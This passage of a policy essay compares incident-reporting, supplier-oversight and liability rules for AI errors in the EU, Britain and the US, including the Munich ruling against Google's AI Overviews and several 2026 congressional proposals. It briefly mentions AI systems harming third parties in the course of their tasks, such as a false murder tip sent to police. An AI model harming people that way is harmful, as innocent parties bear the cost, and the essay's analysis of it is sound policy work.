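| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
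| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The list doesn't include how many people see a falsehood. A provider has nothing to report if ten million people read about an invented eye disease and none comes to serious harm. It would probably have to report the death of one person who followed false dosage advice, since the Act includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

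Defamation is a borderline case for the last row of the table. A false claim about a living person may breach the EU's data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right and require personal data to be accurate. Read literally, the row could then cover an error as minor as a wrong birthday, which is almost certainly not intended. The Munich publishers would be in a weaker position, because those rules protect people, not companies.

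The deadlines also don't start until the provider learns of the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip in its own logs. When a clinic or shop uses the provider's model, complaints may go to that business and never reach the provider, so the deadline never starts. Requiring downstream companies to forward reports would help, although most complaints about wrong answers would be trivial.

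The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Its rules for those systems were due to apply in August 2026, but a package of amendments delays most of them until December 2027. Ordinary search summaries and general assistants would usually fall outside this category.

American state laws are narrower still. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also limits the term to certain dangers, such as help with making weapons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a 2026 federal draft that drops the words "single incident". This could matter for errors in a shared model, which may do a little harm in each of many places. But if the draft keeps the list of dangers,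 a false drug dose would still not qualify, however many people were given that answer.

Public databases have looser criteria. The OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists the Munich Overviews as an incident because they had harmed the publishers' reputations, and the OECD's monitor also has an entry for bixonimania. Nobody has to report incidents to the monitor, so it relies mainly on news coverage. Its summary of the Munich case is marked as AI-generated and overstates Google's argument as being that users are responsible for AI content. The argument recorded in the judgment is that users can check the links.

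### Lessons from banks and the cloud

Financial regulators have more experience with many companies depending on the same supplier, because banks rent computing from the same few cloud providers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave it.

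EU supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical. They consider how much damage its failure would do, how many important firms depend on it and how easily those firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies, recommend changes and fine those that don't cooperate. A bank that uses Gemini through Google's cloud may therefore already have a supervised supplier, although the supervisors didn't designate Google for the accuracy of its models.

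Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, when its rules for critical third parties took effect. The Treasury chooses the companies and the financial regulators supervise them. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not having designated any companies.

Regulators have noticed that AI adds a risk that arises while a supplier's service is running normally, separate from the danger of an outage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warned in 2024 about dependence on a few AI suppliers and about similar models making markets move together. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

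Existing regulations are designed mainly for failures that people notice, such as a cloud outage. Every customer knows about an outage within minutes, and a bank can practise switching to another provider. But everything appears to work when a model gives a false answer about an obscure tax rule. A backup model from another developer would satisfy a bank's plan for leaving its supplier, yet it might give the same false answer.

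Supervisors could adapt the rules to make banks test their main and backup models on the same questions and report how often both are wrong. They could also extend DORA's register to record model versions, so that investigators could see which banks' products run on the same weights. Shops, clinics and schools have no comparable register, and a public one could reveal commercial secrets or help attackers find products with a known weakness. A confidential register for regulators would avoid most of these risks.

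Competition authorities have a smaller role. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without leaving Search, and that it attribute their content properly. Better attribution would make false answers easier to trace. But if reliable publishers opted out and others didn't, Overviews would have to rely more on weaker pages.

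### Proposals in Congress

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms, and state legislators then turned to transparency instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The first serious federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also focused on oversight. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it would have overridden several state laws on AI developers but not generally applicable laws, which would normally include defamation law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would block so many state laws.

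In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the oversight part as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An auditor could test for false answers, though neither measure is aimed at them.

By December, Congress had three major proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

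The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, bears most directly on shared models. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An injured person could then seek damages directly from the developer, even if another company ran the agent. The false tip to the Philadelphia police looks like a good example of such an action. The draft applies less clearly to a false sentence in a search summary, which people would not ordinarily call an action. If an agent emailed the same sentence to a customer, a court might have to decide whether that was an action. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, so they are very unlikely to apply before mid-2028.

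### The costs of stricter rules

Critics of the Munich ruling fear that companies will remove too much. An Overview earns Google very little, while a breach of the injunction can cost €250,000, so deleting a disputed answer will often be cheaper than checking it. A business that cheats its customers could exploit this to get accurate warnings removed, particularly since the court wouldn't accept anonymous reviews as proof. Search Engine Journal's *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* predicts that cautious companies will stop their answer engines from naming businesses that the engines might confuse with others.

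Removing the Overview would have helped the Munich publishers, and readers could still have found the reviews in the ordinary results. The objection is stronger for chatbots, which have no list of links to show instead. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could switch off Overviews in Germany, but that some chatbot companies might have to leave any country that followed the Munich court. Such departures seem unlikely if courts require checks only after a complaint, and much more likely if they expect every answer to be right the first time.

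A small company, such as a clinic that pays a few hundred euros a month for a chatbot, can't audit a model with a trillion parameters and has little bargaining power to make the supplier cover its losses. If only the clinic is liable, the party least able to fix the weights pays for the errors they cause. Making the supplier liable for those errors would be fairer, but somebody would have to trace each error to the weights, the prompt or a retrieved page, and the evidence is usually in the supplier's logs.

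Reporting and audit duties can also favour large developers. If they cost $1 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while Alphabet would spend a negligible share. The draft Great American AI Act would have exempted developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Such a threshold protects the smallest developers but does less for those just above it, who are among the most likely to offer a real alternative.

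Liability could increase monoculture even if it made each product more accurate. A bank's lawyers would prefer the model with the lowest error rate and a supplier rich enough to compensate the bank, and other banks' lawyers would probably choose the same one. As in the hiring model, choices that suit each company would leave others worse off, in this case the banks' customers, who would lose an independent check. A rule that rewarded companies for testing a second model could offset this, but only if the test measured the errors the models share rather than just counting suppliers.
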